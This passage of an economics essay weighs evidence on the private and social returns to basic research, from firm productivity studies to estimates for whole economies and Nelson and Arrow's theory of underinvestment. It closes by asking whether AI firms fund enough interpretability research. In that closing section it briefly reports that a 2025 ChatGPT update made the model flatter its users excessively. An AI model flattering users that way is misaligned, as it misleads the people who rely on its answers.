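| High-tech | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Low-tech | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Czarnitzki and Thorwarth suggested that high-tech firms know enough to recognise and use what they find through basic research. This is plausible, but Griliches's results do not show the same pattern. In separate equations for 19 industries, he found that the basic share had a positive effect in 14. The effect was statistically significant in six, including wood and paper, oil, and aircraft, but not in drugs or electronics. Each industry's sample was small, so he could easily have missed a real effect in drugs.

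The evidence on firm size conflicts too. Among high-tech firms in Flanders, Czarnitzki and Thorwarth found no premium for small firms, a premium of 2.6 for medium-sized firms and one of 8.3 for large firms. They thought large firms gained more because they have more projects in which to use a discovery. But Lichtenberg and Siegel found similar returns across their three size groups (131, 156 and 130 percent, from smallest to largest). If the premium came from a general feature of basic research, the studies should agree more about where it is largest.

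Two studies found no advantage for basic research outside the United States. Czarnitzki and Thorwarth report that Hall and Mairesse (1995), in *Exploring the relationship between R&D and productivity in French manufacturing firms*, associated basic research with 5 or 9 percent lower productivity. Mansfield, in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, found that applied R&D had earned high returns in Japan but saw no evidence of relatively high returns on basic research there.

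### Whether basic research makes firms productive

All these estimates are correlations, and causation may run the other way. Griliches warned that successful firms may simply be able to afford basic research, along with other "luxury pursuits". His profit results give some reason to suspect this. When he used 1972 profit rates instead of output, the premium was between 30 and 60, which he thought was possibly too large to be credible.

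A fairly small difference between firms could produce the whole premium. Suppose basic research is worth no more than other R&D, and well-managed firms produce 5 percent more than others for unrelated reasons. Suppose their managers also like to plan far ahead, so the basic share of their R&D is 10 percentage points higher. The coefficient on the basic share would then be 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. Dividing this by g, which is 0.115 in one of Griliches's equations for 1972, would give a premium of 4.3, almost exactly what he found.

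Griliches tried to deal with this problem by explaining productivity growth between 1966 and 1977 instead of the level of productivity. A firm that is always 5 percent more productive than its rivals has no advantage in this comparison, because its productivity grows no faster than theirs. Productivity still grew faster at firms with a higher basic share. A share 7.1 percentage points above the average went with growth 0.42 percentage points a year faster.

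He calculated from this that basic research had about seven times the effect of other R&D, but he assumed that the faster growth would last forever and discounted it at 5 percent a year. His data covered about 11 years. If the faster growth lasted ten years, the same calculation would give about 2.6 times the effect.

The ratio also fell, from 7 to 3.2, when Griliches allowed each industry to have its own rate of progress. (Over ten years it would be only about 1.2.) He suggested that part of the benefit of a firm's basic research spreads to other firms in its industry. If so, the lower figure leaves out this spillover and understates the value of basic research. But firms in fast-moving industries may simply do more basic research, in which case the lower figure is the better one. His data cannot separate the two explanations.

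Using growth rates does not rule out reverse causation either. Griliches measured the basic share in 1972, about halfway through the period, so a firm that did well in the late 1960s could have spent some of its profits on the basic research he recorded. Growth rates do remove any constant advantage a firm gets from good managers, but good managers may also make it grow faster every year. Lichtenberg and Siegel's estimates are also open to reverse causation, because they compared productivity growth with research spending in the same few years.

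More convincing evidence would come from following each firm over time to see whether its productivity rose after it increased its basic share. Neither Griliches nor Lichtenberg and Siegel did this. Czarnitzki and Thorwarth call one set of their estimates fixed-effects estimates, which usually means comparing a firm with itself over time, but they controlled for each firm's average output from before the study. They had a good reason to avoid the usual method, because it gives misleading results if a firm's sales affect its later spending on research, and their tests suggested that sales did affect it.

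Evidence on R&D as a whole suggests that such a comparison might find little. Griliches and Mairesse (1981), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, studied 133 large American firms from 1966 to 1977. Firms with more R&D were much more productive than firms with less, but the relationship nearly disappeared for changes within each firm. The within-firm result may understate the effect of R&D, because a firm's accumulated research changes slowly and errors in the data can hide the effect of small changes. The effect of basic research would be even harder to detect, because it made up only about 3 percent of the average firm's R&D.

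Another approach is to find something that changes a firm's basic research without otherwise affecting its productivity, as the oddities of NIH committees did for grants. Griliches could think of nothing suitable except the firm's own figures from earlier years. Czarnitzki and Thorwarth used such figures, together with industry averages, to test for reverse causation and found no sign of it, though they acknowledged that their sample might be too small to reveal it. A firm with good managers this year also usually had them last year, so its earlier figures have the same problem.

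### What the basic share may stand for

Mansfield also found that firms in chemicals and petroleum introduced more major innovations if they devoted more of a given R&D budget to basic research. He cautioned that basic research might be "a surrogate for something else" in this result, and the caution applies equally to the productivity premium.

The basic share of R&D may be a proxy for long-term research of any kind. Mansfield found that industries whose R&D was more long-term had faster productivity growth between 1948 and 1966, even when he held constant their spending on basic and applied research. Griliches, Lichtenberg and Siegel, and Czarnitzki and Thorwarth had no measure of how long-term a firm's projects were. Firms might therefore be able to earn some of the premium they found through long-term applied research, without doing any basic research.

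The basic research share is less likely to be a proxy for bold attempts at new products. In data from 108 firms, Mansfield found that the largest firms did more than their share of basic research in most industries, but generally less than their share of R&D on entirely new products and processes.

Firms may also differ in what they call basic research. In Flanders, low-tech firms classed an average of 7 percent of their R&D as basic, compared with 6 percent for high-tech firms, and Austrian figures show a similar pattern. The Flemish difference is not statistically significant, but one would expect drug and electronics firms to do much more basic research than makers of food and furniture. If low-tech firms use the term loosely, that alone could explain why they show no premium, because random labelling errors pull an estimate towards zero. Non-random errors could instead raise the estimated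 premium, for instance if a prosperous firm calls its most ambitious engineering "basic research" while a struggling one calls the same work development.

Differences in opportunity can mislead in another way because, as Griliches pointed out, firms with the best prospects for research will probably do the most of it. Suppose a drug company has promising questions to study and a brick maker has none. The drug company spends heavily on basic research and does well, while the brick maker sensibly spends nothing. An equation that assumes the same premium for both will seem to show that the brick maker would gain a lot by copying the drug company, when it would gain nothing. In this case basic research does cause the drug company's success, but the premium exaggerates what the average firm could earn.

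Griliches described his evidence as prima facie support for the importance of basic research, not proof, and that description still fits all these studies. Several samples from two countries and four decades show a positive premium, so it is probably not an accident of one data set. But its size is very uncertain, and nobody has shown how much of it basic research causes.

### Whose return, and on which research

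Even if the premium were entirely causal, it would mostly measure the private return, because the firm's value added leaves out customers' gains and most of what rivals learn. Value added also includes sales taken from competitors, which are no gain to society. If the premium in the private return is 3, the premium in the social return could therefore be higher or lower.

Federally funded R&D shows how much the method can miss. Lichtenberg and Siegel estimated that firms earned 35 percent a year on R&D they funded themselves and only about 3 percent on R&D the government funded, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But Griliches noted that firms mostly sell the results of government-funded research back to the government at cost plus a fee. A better radar therefore need not raise the measured productivity of the firm that designed it. Basic research whose benefits go mainly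 to outsiders would look just as unproductive.

The research is also of a special kind, because profit-seeking firms chose it and presumably expected some of it to help their business. Much of it is probably oriented basic research in the OECD's sense. It also had to affect output quickly to be measured, because Czarnitzki and Thorwarth compared output with research from only one year earlier. They argued, however, that firms' spending on basic research is steady enough for one year to stand in for several.

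Finally, the premium applies to firms that spend very little on basic research and a great deal on using the results. Mansfield thought part of the premium might arise because applied work goes better alongside some basic research. Suppose a chemist's study of how a catalyst works saves 30 engineers a year of trial and error. The saving would correctly count as a return to basic research in the equation, but the study was valuable because the engineers were there to use it. A second chemist might save them much less time, and neither chemist's work would save any time in a laboratory without engineers.

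## Estimates of the return for whole economies

Economists first tried to include what customers and rivals gain from research by adding up the costs and benefits of particular inventions. Griliches estimated in 1958 that hybrid corn had brought at least $7 for every dollar of research on it. A Clinton White House review of such work puts the social return on government research in agriculture at 35 to 50 percent a year on average, and gives medians of 56 and 99 percent for two collections of industrial innovations. But Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, warn that such figures may suffer from survivorship bias. An estimate for a whole economy avoids this bias because total research spending includes the failures. It also captures most of the gains to customers and rivals, because they are part of total output.

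### A year without innovation

Jones and Summers imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's spending on innovation, but from then on it reaches every level of productivity a year late. The ratio of benefits to costs is

(g / r) / (x / y)

where g is the yearly growth of output per person, r is the discount rate, and x / y is the share of output that the country spends on innovation.

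In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year, and R&D spending has been about 2.7 percent of output. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent gain of 1.8 percent is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of one year's output. Dividing this by the 2.7 percent spent on R&D gives a benefit of $13.30 per dollar. The internal rate of return is 0.018 / 0.027, or 67 percent a year. The benefit per dollar falls to $9.50 at a discount rate of 7 percent and rises to $66.70 at 1 percent.

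These results assume that R&D causes all growth in output per person, that it does so immediately, and that nobody has to spend anything else to make use of it. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits begin after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits begin after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
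| Firms' net investment counts as a cost | $5.30 | 27% |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.00 | 20% |

The 6.5-year lag is a weighted average of the three years Jones and Summers assume for development, the six for applied research and the 20 for basic research, which makes up only 17 percent of American R&D spending. They also count investment as a cost because many ideas are useless until someone builds them into equipment. A better microprocessor design helps nobody until a factory makes the chips. Firms' net investment adds another 4 percent of output, which raises the total cost from 2.7 to 6.7 percent of output.

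Some growth may also cost nothing. Workers get better with practice, and a Swedish ironworks at Horndal became more productive with no apparent investment. Nobody has measured how much of all growth comes free in this way, but if half did, every benefit in the table would halve, and the lowest would be $2. Jones and Summers mention this possibility and still call the return large, but a $2 benefit doesn't fit well with their conclusion that even very conservative assumptions rarely give less than $4. If three-quarters of growth were free, the $4 would fall to $1 and the spending would only break even.

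Other errors make the estimate too low. Official statistics probably overstate inflation and so understate growth, and GDP leaves out the value of living longer. Correcting for either could raise the estimate from $13.30 to around $20.

The calculation covers all R&D, most of which is product development. If basic research had contributed nothing to growth, the other 83 percent of spending would have returned about $16 per dollar. If basic research had caused all the growth, it would have returned about $78 per dollar. Either case is consistent with the $13.30 average, and Jones and Summers leave open which kinds of research have the highest returns. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy finds their thought experiment compelling but notes that it can't show whether government research does better or worse than the average.

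### Changes in the federal research budget

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimated the return on government research from what happened after Congress changed the budget. Congress may change research spending because of the state of the economy, which can affect later productivity in other ways. So Fieldhouse and Mertens used budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to investigate why Congress made each change.

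"The Returns to Government R&D" covers research funding at the Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation from 1947 to 2019. It identifies 257 large changes, defined as rises of at least 5 percent or falls of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. It excludes 46 that were made in response to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus. The rest were made for other reasons, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

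Fieldhouse and Mertens then compared productivity over the next 15 years with what earlier trends would have predicted. They also controlled for share prices in industries such as high technology, because investors may spot promising ideas long before they affect productivity. Without this step, they might have credited Congress with advances that would have happened anyway.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, an increase in nondefence research had no clear effect on productivity for several years. The effect became statistically significant between eight and 15 years after Congress approved the money. By the end of that period, business productivity was about 0.2 percent higher for each 1 percent added to the government's accumulated research. Part of the delay arose because agencies often took years to spend the money.

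Some of the gain was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, roads and water systems after these increases. Fieldhouse and Mertens removed the estimated effect of this building and found an elasticity of about 0.06 for nondefence research. The accumulated stock of this research averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so adding 1 percent to it costs about 0.039 percent of GDP and raises output by about 0.06 percent. Each dollar therefore yields about $1.50 of extra output a year, or 150 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens' own estimates range from 140 to 210 percent a year, compared with 150 to 300 percent in an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*.

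These rates aren't directly comparable with Mansfield's much lower 28 percent for academic research, because they measure the yearly gain from research that is already part of the stock, without discounting for any wait before it becomes useful. If a dollar brought in $1.50 every year starting in the eighth year, the internal rate of return would be about 27 percent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that defence research led to a lasting rise in productivity within 15 years, but their estimates varied too much to support any conclusion. They suggest that secrecy may limit spillovers, that more of the money may go to development, or that the benefits may take longer to appear. They also cite a study of OECD countries by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, which found that defence research raised productivity.

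Nondefence increases put relatively more money into basic research, which may explain part of the contrast, but the defence and nondefence budgets also differ in secrecy, in who does the work and in what the work is for. Most of the extra nondefence money went to NASA, followed by the NIH, and most of the budget changes had a specific long-term mission. The high return is therefore largely evidence about ambitious programmes that had a goal and funded some basic research in pursuing it.

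Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate is closer to a marginal return than Jones and Summers's baseline, because it compares more spending with less, and unlike Azoulay and colleagues' count of patents per NIH dollar, it is in money. Its main weakness is that it rests on few independent periods. The data cover 74 years in one country, which is only about five separate 15-year periods, and one of those included the moon landings. Dyèvre (2024) lends the estimate some support, having reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. He used data on individual firms and differences in patent examiners' leniency, and concluded that falling government research could explain about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth.

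### The cost of cutting science

In early 2025 the Trump administration tried to cancel or freeze billions of dollars in research grants. That April, *Preliminary Estimates of the Macroeconomic Costs of Cutting Federal Funding for Scientific Research* (González, Montecino and Ramaswamy, 2025) estimated that a permanent 25 percent cut in federal funding for nondefence research would leave GDP 3.8 percent lower after 25 to 30 years than it would be without the cut.

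They took an elasticity of 0.11 from Fieldhouse and Mertens's work and multiplied it by 25 percent, which gives a 2.75 percent fall in productivity. Lower productivity makes investment less profitable, so firms in their model also end up with 4.3 percent less capital, which accounts for the rest of the lost GDP. The estimate is a calculation of what would follow if Fieldhouse and Mertens were right, so it isn't independent evidence that government research pays.

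The elasticity of 0.11 may also be the wrong one, because Fieldhouse and Mertens explain in their December 2025 version that it applies to all government research. Their figure for nondefence research alone is 0.06, which would make the loss of GDP about 2.1 percent. That is still large compared with the savings from a 25 percent cut, which would be only about 0.15 percent of GDP a year.

Casselman (2025), in *Trump's cuts to science funding could hurt US economy, study shows*, reported that the damage could equal that of a major recession. The comparison is right about the size of the loss but could mislead people about its timing. A 3.8 percent loss spread over 25 to 30 years would slow annual growth by about 0.14 percentage points, which would be hard to notice in any one year. But the loss would be permanent, unlike the loss from most recessions.

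The Science Coalition, an advocacy group, used the same figures in its one-page summary *The Cost of Cutting Federal Investments in Basic Science* (2025), warning that a 25 percent cut would cost the average American $5,000 in income. The title refers to basic science, but the figures are for all nondefence research, including development work at NASA. González and colleagues assumed that every research dollar is equally productive, whichever agency spends it. They estimated that halving NASA's research budget would lower GDP by 2.2 percent and that halving the National Science Foundation's would lower it by 0.7 percent, a difference due only to NASA's larger budget. Their model therefore can't show whether cutting basic research would do more harm than cutting other research.

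*How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, models a 20 percent cut, or $40.7 billion a year, over a shorter period of ten years. If productivity responds as slowly as Fieldhouse and Mertens found, a ten-year projection should miss much of the eventual loss.

### Basic and applied research in French firms

Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019), in *Back to Basics*, do separate basic from applied research, using a model of the economy fitted to data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. In the model, applied research improves products only in the industry it is meant for, while basic research can also lead to improvements in other industries, where the firm that paid for it may not do business.

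Nobody can observe these spillovers directly, so Akcigit and colleagues inferred them from how firms invest. A company that makes chemicals, textiles and packaging has more ways to use an unexpected finding than one that makes only chemicals. If basic research often produces findings useful in other industries, companies in many industries should do relatively more of it. The French data showed this pattern, and its strength indicates how large the spillovers are. Akcigit and colleagues also used patent citations to estimate how much a typical basic or applied advance contributes to later inventions.

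In one model of the economy, firms ignore 68 percent of the benefits that their basic research brings to other industries. The resulting mix of research harms people about as much as a 4.6 percent cut in their consumption. An ideal planner would not spend much more on research in total, but would move money from applied to basic research. Firms in the model do too much applied research, partly because they compete to take each other's markets.

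A tax credit that treats all research alike therefore encourages some research that firms already overdo. The best policy in the model subsidises basic research by 49 percent and applied research by 11 percent. Firms would have a reason to relabel applied work as basic, but Akcigit and colleagues found that the policy would still help if firms mislabelled less than about half of it. IMF economists also favour subsidising firms' basic research. According to SSTI's *Funding basic science research leads to stronger economic growth*, they think funding only public research neglects what companies and public laboratories gain from each other.

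If Akcigit and colleagues are right, the next dollar of basic research is worth more to society than the next dollar of applied research. Funders need this comparison, and none of the other studies of whole economies makes it. But the result depends heavily on the model. When Akcigit and colleagues removed the distinction between basic and applied research, the best policy was to discourage research. As with the basic research premium, better managers or spare money could explain why some firms do more basic research. Akcigit and colleagues tested for several such differences, but they couldn't assign firms to industries at random.

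The French firms' research was also not purely curiosity-driven. Akcigit and colleagues class it with Pasteur's work in Stokes's scheme, as a search for understanding inspired by practical use. Their argument for a 49 percent subsidy therefore applies to that kind of research in companies. They argue separately for public basic research, which in their model makes firms' own research more productive.

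### When ideas get harder to find

High returns seem to conflict with evidence that research is becoming less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In the industries, products and firms they examined, the number of researchers had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

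Research productivity in this sense is the percentage improvement per researcher. The return also depends on what the improvement is worth, which rises with the number of people who use the product. Suppose that 100 researchers once doubled the density of chips, and that this was worth $100 million. If a doubling now takes 1,800 researchers but is worth $1.8 billion, research productivity has fallen by 94 percent, yet each researcher still produces $1 million of value.

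The same applies to the whole economy. If the number of researchers grows by 2 percent a year while output per person grows at a constant rate, research productivity halves about every 35 years. Jones and Summers's ratio stays at 13.3 as long as research takes the same share of output, but it would fall if steady growth required a rising share. For example, if the country had to spend 5.4 percent of output on research to keep growing at 1.8 percent, the ratio would halve to about 6.7.

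Whether the country should hire more researchers now is a separate question, and Jones and Summers examine it with a second equation:

productivity growth = δ × A^(θ − 1) × L^σ

Here A is the current level of productivity, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If θ is below 1, growth gets harder as productivity rises, which is what Bloom and colleagues observed. If σ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers today less than doubles growth, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. To get the marginal return, Jones and Summers multiply the average return by

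σ / [1 + (σ − θ)(g / r)]

They tried several values of θ, each time choosing the σ that fits American growth. The marginal benefit ranged from $3.70 to $11.40 per dollar. The lowest figure comes from a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.23. With these values, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of innovation by only 17 percent, but the extra research would still be worth more than it cost because later researchers could build on it.

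That range starts from the $13.30 average, which leaves out lags and the cost of capital. If we apply the same factor of 0.28 to the $4 estimate, an extra dollar returns only about $1.10. So even with falling research productivity, the marginal return could be very good, or it could barely cover the cost.

In Akcigit and colleagues' model, cuts in public research over 30 years account for about half of the fall in American research productivity, because firms had less new science to build on. If this is right, more public basic research could reverse some of the fall. But they fitted the model to French firms, and Bloom and colleagues' data don't show how much of the decline came from these cuts.

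The table below compares these estimates with two from earlier sections. None of the social rates of return is for basic research alone.

| Source | Kind of research | Average or marginal | Private or social | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Recent academic research | Average | Social | 28% a year |
| Lichtenberg and Siegel | Firms' own basic research | Marginal, from differences between firms | Mostly private | 134% a year |
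| Clinton White House | Government research in agriculture | Mostly average | Social | 35–50% a year |
| Jones and Summers | All American R&D | Average | Social | $13.30 per dollar (67% a year), or $4 with all capital costs |
| Jones and Summers | All American R&D | Marginal | Social | $3.70–$11.40 per dollar, before lags and capital costs |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Nondefence government research | Marginal | Social | 140–210% a year, not discounted for delay |
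| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Defence research | Marginal | Social | Inconclusive |
| González and colleagues | Nondefence government research | Effect of a 25% cut | Social | GDP 3.8% lower after 25–30 years |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Firms' basic and applied research | Marginal | Gap between private and social | Best subsidies 49% for basic and 11% for applied; no rate of return |

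## Why firms underinvest in basic research, and whether AI firms do

Akcigit and colleagues estimate that firms ignore 68 percent of the benefit their basic research brings to other industries. Their estimate quantifies a theory that Richard Nelson set out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Arrow generalized in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). The theory explains how a market can pay for too little research even when the research is an excellent investment, and it is still the main economic argument for public funding.

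### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Arrow gave three reasons why firms underinvest in research. The first is that any number of people can use the same piece of knowledge at once. Serving an extra user costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is zero, but at that price nobody has a financial reason to produce it.

The second is that the firm that paid for the knowledge cannot easily keep it to itself. Using it in a product reveals part of it, and employees take it with them when they leave. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Patents only partly solve this. Suppose a laboratory discovers that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that purpose should pay the laboratory, as should any inventor whom the discovery prompts to test related metals, and anyone who benefits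 from what that inventor finds. No patent office could keep track of all those payments.

The third reason is risk. A firm cannot insure a research project against failure, because the insurance would weaken its incentive to succeed. A large company can spread the risk over many projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

He thought these problems were worst in basic research, whose results are mainly useful for doing more research. Nelson had argued in 1959 that a company gains more from basic research if it makes many different products, and Akcigit and colleagues later based their estimate on this idea.

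### Five projects for one company

Suppose a chemical company is considering five research projects that cost $1 million each. It would keep 30 percent of the benefits, and customers and other firms would get the rest. All amounts are discounted to their value today.

| Project | Total benefit | Company's share | Pays for the company? | Pays for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6.0 million | $1.8 million | Yes | Yes |
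| B | $4.0 million | $1.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| C | $3.0 million | $0.9 million | No | Yes |
| D | $2.0 million | $0.6 million | No | Yes |
| E | $0.8 million | $0.24 million | No | No |

The company stops after project B because it would lose $100,000 on project C. Society as a whole would gain $2 million from C after costs. Skipping both C and D costs society $3 million.

Risk widens the gap. Suppose project C offers a one-in-ten chance of $30 million. A small company might turn it down even if the company could keep half the benefits, because the project will probably fail and the company may not survive to try again. A government that funds 50 such projects has a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success.

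The theory allows for firms doing some basic research, since A and B could both be basic. Nelson argued that when firms do basic research, it is a sign that society should have more of it. A firm stops where another project would only break even for the firm, though that project would still be worth more to society than it costs. But Nelson's argument assumes that there are more good projects to fund. If the firm's only options were A, B and E, it would choose the right ones despite keeping only 30 percent of the benefits. Large spillovers alone therefore don't prove underinvestment.

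Arrow also showed that perfect patents would not fully solve the problem for radical inventions. Suppose people buy 100 − P units of a product each day at a price of P dollars, and competition keeps the price at the production cost of $60 a unit. An inventor who cuts the cost to $50 can charge manufacturers a royalty of $10 on each of the 40 units they sell. That earns $400 a day, or 89 percent of the $450 that society would gain if everyone could use the invention freely. If the inventor cuts the cost to $10 instead, the most profitable royalty is $45 a unit, which earns $2,025 a day, or 62 percent of the potential gain of $3,250.

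Stronger patents can also slow later research. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) admitted he was wrong and gave the example of a patent on an antibody that recognises stem cells. The patent also claimed other antibodies that recognise the same natural target, which in effect gave the holder control of the target. Such a patent raises the owner's share of the benefits but may lower the total by keeping other researchers out.

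### Why firms do basic research anyway

Some firms have done a lot of basic research. The telephone company AT&T employed 15,000 people at Bell Labs in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with PhDs (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018, *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*). Fourteen Nobel Prize winners have worked there.

AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of a 1990 article by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, lists several reasons. Established firms can wait for a long-term investment to pay off. Some firms make basic discoveries by accident while working on something practical. Others do basic research to stay in touch with scientists elsewhere, or to show a buyer such as a government that they are competent.

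Most of these are private returns that a simple version of the theory overlooks. They increase the firm's share of the benefits but don't eliminate the spillovers. The accidental discoveries are different, because a firm that discovers something fundamental while fixing a product has not shown that it would have funded a search for it.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made a more serious objection in 1989. They pointed out that research produces new information and also teaches a firm to understand information from elsewhere. For example, a university professor supplied the biotechnology company Amgen with purified samples of EPO, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Amgen's scientists knew enough to work out the hormone's structure and find its gene. They learned to manufacture EPO before their rivals did, and Amgen won the patents.

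If Cohen and Levinthal are right, spillovers can encourage research as well as discourage it, because a firm has more reason to employ scientists when there is more outside knowledge to use. In the example above, suppose that project C would also help the company's chemists follow university research, and that this help is worth $200,000. Project C is then worth $1.1 million to the company, so the company will fund it, but it still won't fund project D. A firm also needs only enough research to keep up with other people's discoveries, and someone still has to fund the research that produces them.

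### The retreat from corporate science

American companies have moved away from research since Rosenberg asked his question. Arora and colleagues report that basic and applied research together fell from 28 percent of corporate R&D in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, with development making up the rest. In an earlier paper, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), they found that company scientists were publishing less in a range of industries and that the value attributable to firms' scientific research had fallen, with no drop in the value attributable to their patents.

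The published version, *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), which covers 1980 to 2006, found that inventors still drew on science, so it had not become less useful. The paper also judged changes in publication practices unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. It linked the decline to globalisation and to firms' narrower range of business. The latter fits Nelson's view that a company needs many products to profit from unpredictable results.

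Research can grow even as its share of R&D falls. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Boom in Industry Research* claimed around 2000 that industry was doing more long-range research than ever. It reported that industrial R&D had grown from $97.1 billion in 1994 to a projected $166 billion in 1999, an increase of 71 percent before adjusting for inflation. If research's share falls from 28 to 20 percent, total R&D has to grow by only 40 percent for research spending to stay level. So both accounts may be right, although figures for total R&D don't show how much of the new money went to long-range work.

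Universities and start-ups may have taken over the work, so the retreat also does not prove that there is now too little research. The number of new companies based on American universities' inventions rose from fewer than 200 in 1995 to more than 900 in 2015, and large firms can buy or license what these companies produce. In Arora and colleagues' model, large firms can do either too much in-house research or too little. They may do too much because they would have to share the profits from a start-up's invention. They may do too little because a firm can profit from a start-up's invention even when it adds little for customers because rivals are selling something nearly identical. Arora and colleagues suggest that the United States has moved from too much to too little, but this comes from their model, and they did not measure the social return on the missing research.

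AI is a partial exception to the retreat. An essay that Caixin (2019) published in Chinese translation argued that hiring machine-learning experts was unlikely to restore corporate research to its former standing. It predicted quick gains, such as better auctions and advertising, and argued that established firms would keep relying on outsiders for inventions. Since then, companies have built the most capable AI models. But one key step was also a textbook spillover. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which competes with Google's products.

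### Kealey's case against public funding

The biochemist Terence Kealey denies that governments need to fund science at all. He argues that firms and private donors paid for plenty of research before governments got involved, and that public money mostly displaces private money. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, says that war pushed the British and American governments into funding research, and that Vannevar Bush wrote his 1945 report because he feared losing the corps of scientists he had recruited. This may be true, but Bush's motives don't affect whether he was right about industry.

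American economic history gives Kealey better support. The United States became a leading industrial power while federal support for university research was limited. Manufacturers employed fewer than 3,000 scientists and engineers in 1921 and nearly 46,000 in 1946, though the war must have helped. But state governments funded many of the universities, and most of the country's leading scientists had trained in Europe, where research was better. American firms could therefore rely on science that other countries had paid for, which not every country can do at once.

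The evidence on displacement is less favourable to him, since Azoulay and colleagues found that extra NIH money led to more company patents. Federal support for academic research also grew more than sixfold after inflation between 1955 and 1965, at a time when more companies were starting their own research. One reason may be that public research gives companies something to work on. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) emphasises that exploratory research complements and guides firms' applied work more than it produces rival products. Displacement could still happen in a particular field, especially one where companies already spend heavily.

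### What an AI firm can keep

Interpretability has some benefits that a firm can keep and others that it can't:

| Benefit | Who gains |
|---|---|
| Finding and fixing faults in a model | Mostly the firm that owns the model, and its customers |
| Sales to customers who have to explain their decisions | The firm, until rivals can offer the same |
| Reputation and recruitment | The firm |
| Published methods for studying networks | Every firm and university that uses them |
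| Scientific discoveries made by studying models trained on scientific data | Partly the firm, but mostly other scientists and the public |
| Lower risk of serious harm from AI | Everyone |

AI firms themselves benefit from interpretability research. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release. Goodfire, a start-up that develops interpretability tools, argues that such tools might have helped OpenAI trace the problem in time. OpenAI would have gained a good deal from that. Interpretability could also help AI firms sell to regulated customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps them from using models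 that nobody can explain.

Interpretability research also spills over between firms. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, began working on interpretability at Google and continued at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Two of Anthropic's competitors therefore paid for some of the early research behind its programme. Arrow had identified employees changing firms as one way that knowledge spreads.

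Safety is probably the largest spillover. Suppose a $100 million interpretability project would prevent an accident that has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening and would do $1 trillion of damage. The project is worth $200 million to the world. If the firm is worth $200 billion, that is the most its shareholders can lose, so preventing the accident is worth at most $40 million to them. A firm that cares only about profit will not fund the project. But if the project also saves the firm $70 million in debugging, the private benefit rises to $110 million and the firm will fund it.

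### Whether AI firms spend too little

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have people working on interpretability, as do start-ups, nonprofits and universities. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups that work on it. Anthropic aimed, he wrote, to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in models. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more. Public money supports some of the academic work. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has helped pay for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Bau that lets outside researchers experiment on the internal workings of large models.

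The firms also publish much of what they learn. Anthropic has described how it found, in one of its commercial models, more than 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Goodfire has published research on subjects including how networks memorise their training data, and it runs a fellowship programme.

Neither Amodei nor Goodfire says how much this work costs. Goodfire's best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, most of them in a handful of companies and academic laboratories. That is very few for such an important technology, but to judge whether it is too few, we would need to know what the next 50 researchers would achieve and what they would otherwise be doing. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, and Anthropic, which was recruiting for it, also have an interest in the answer.

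Heavy spending by the laboratories would not refute the theory either, because there are at least three explanations for it. The first is that a firm can use the research itself. Amodei says Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and tells competitors who object to invest in it themselves. The second is that research helps with recruitment. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biology PhDs had received and found that employers offered substantially lower salaries when they let scientists publish or choose their own research. An AI firm that lets its researchers publish may similarly find it easier to hire them. The third is concern for safety, which the theory of the profit-seeking firm leaves out. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know so little about how very powerful systems work.

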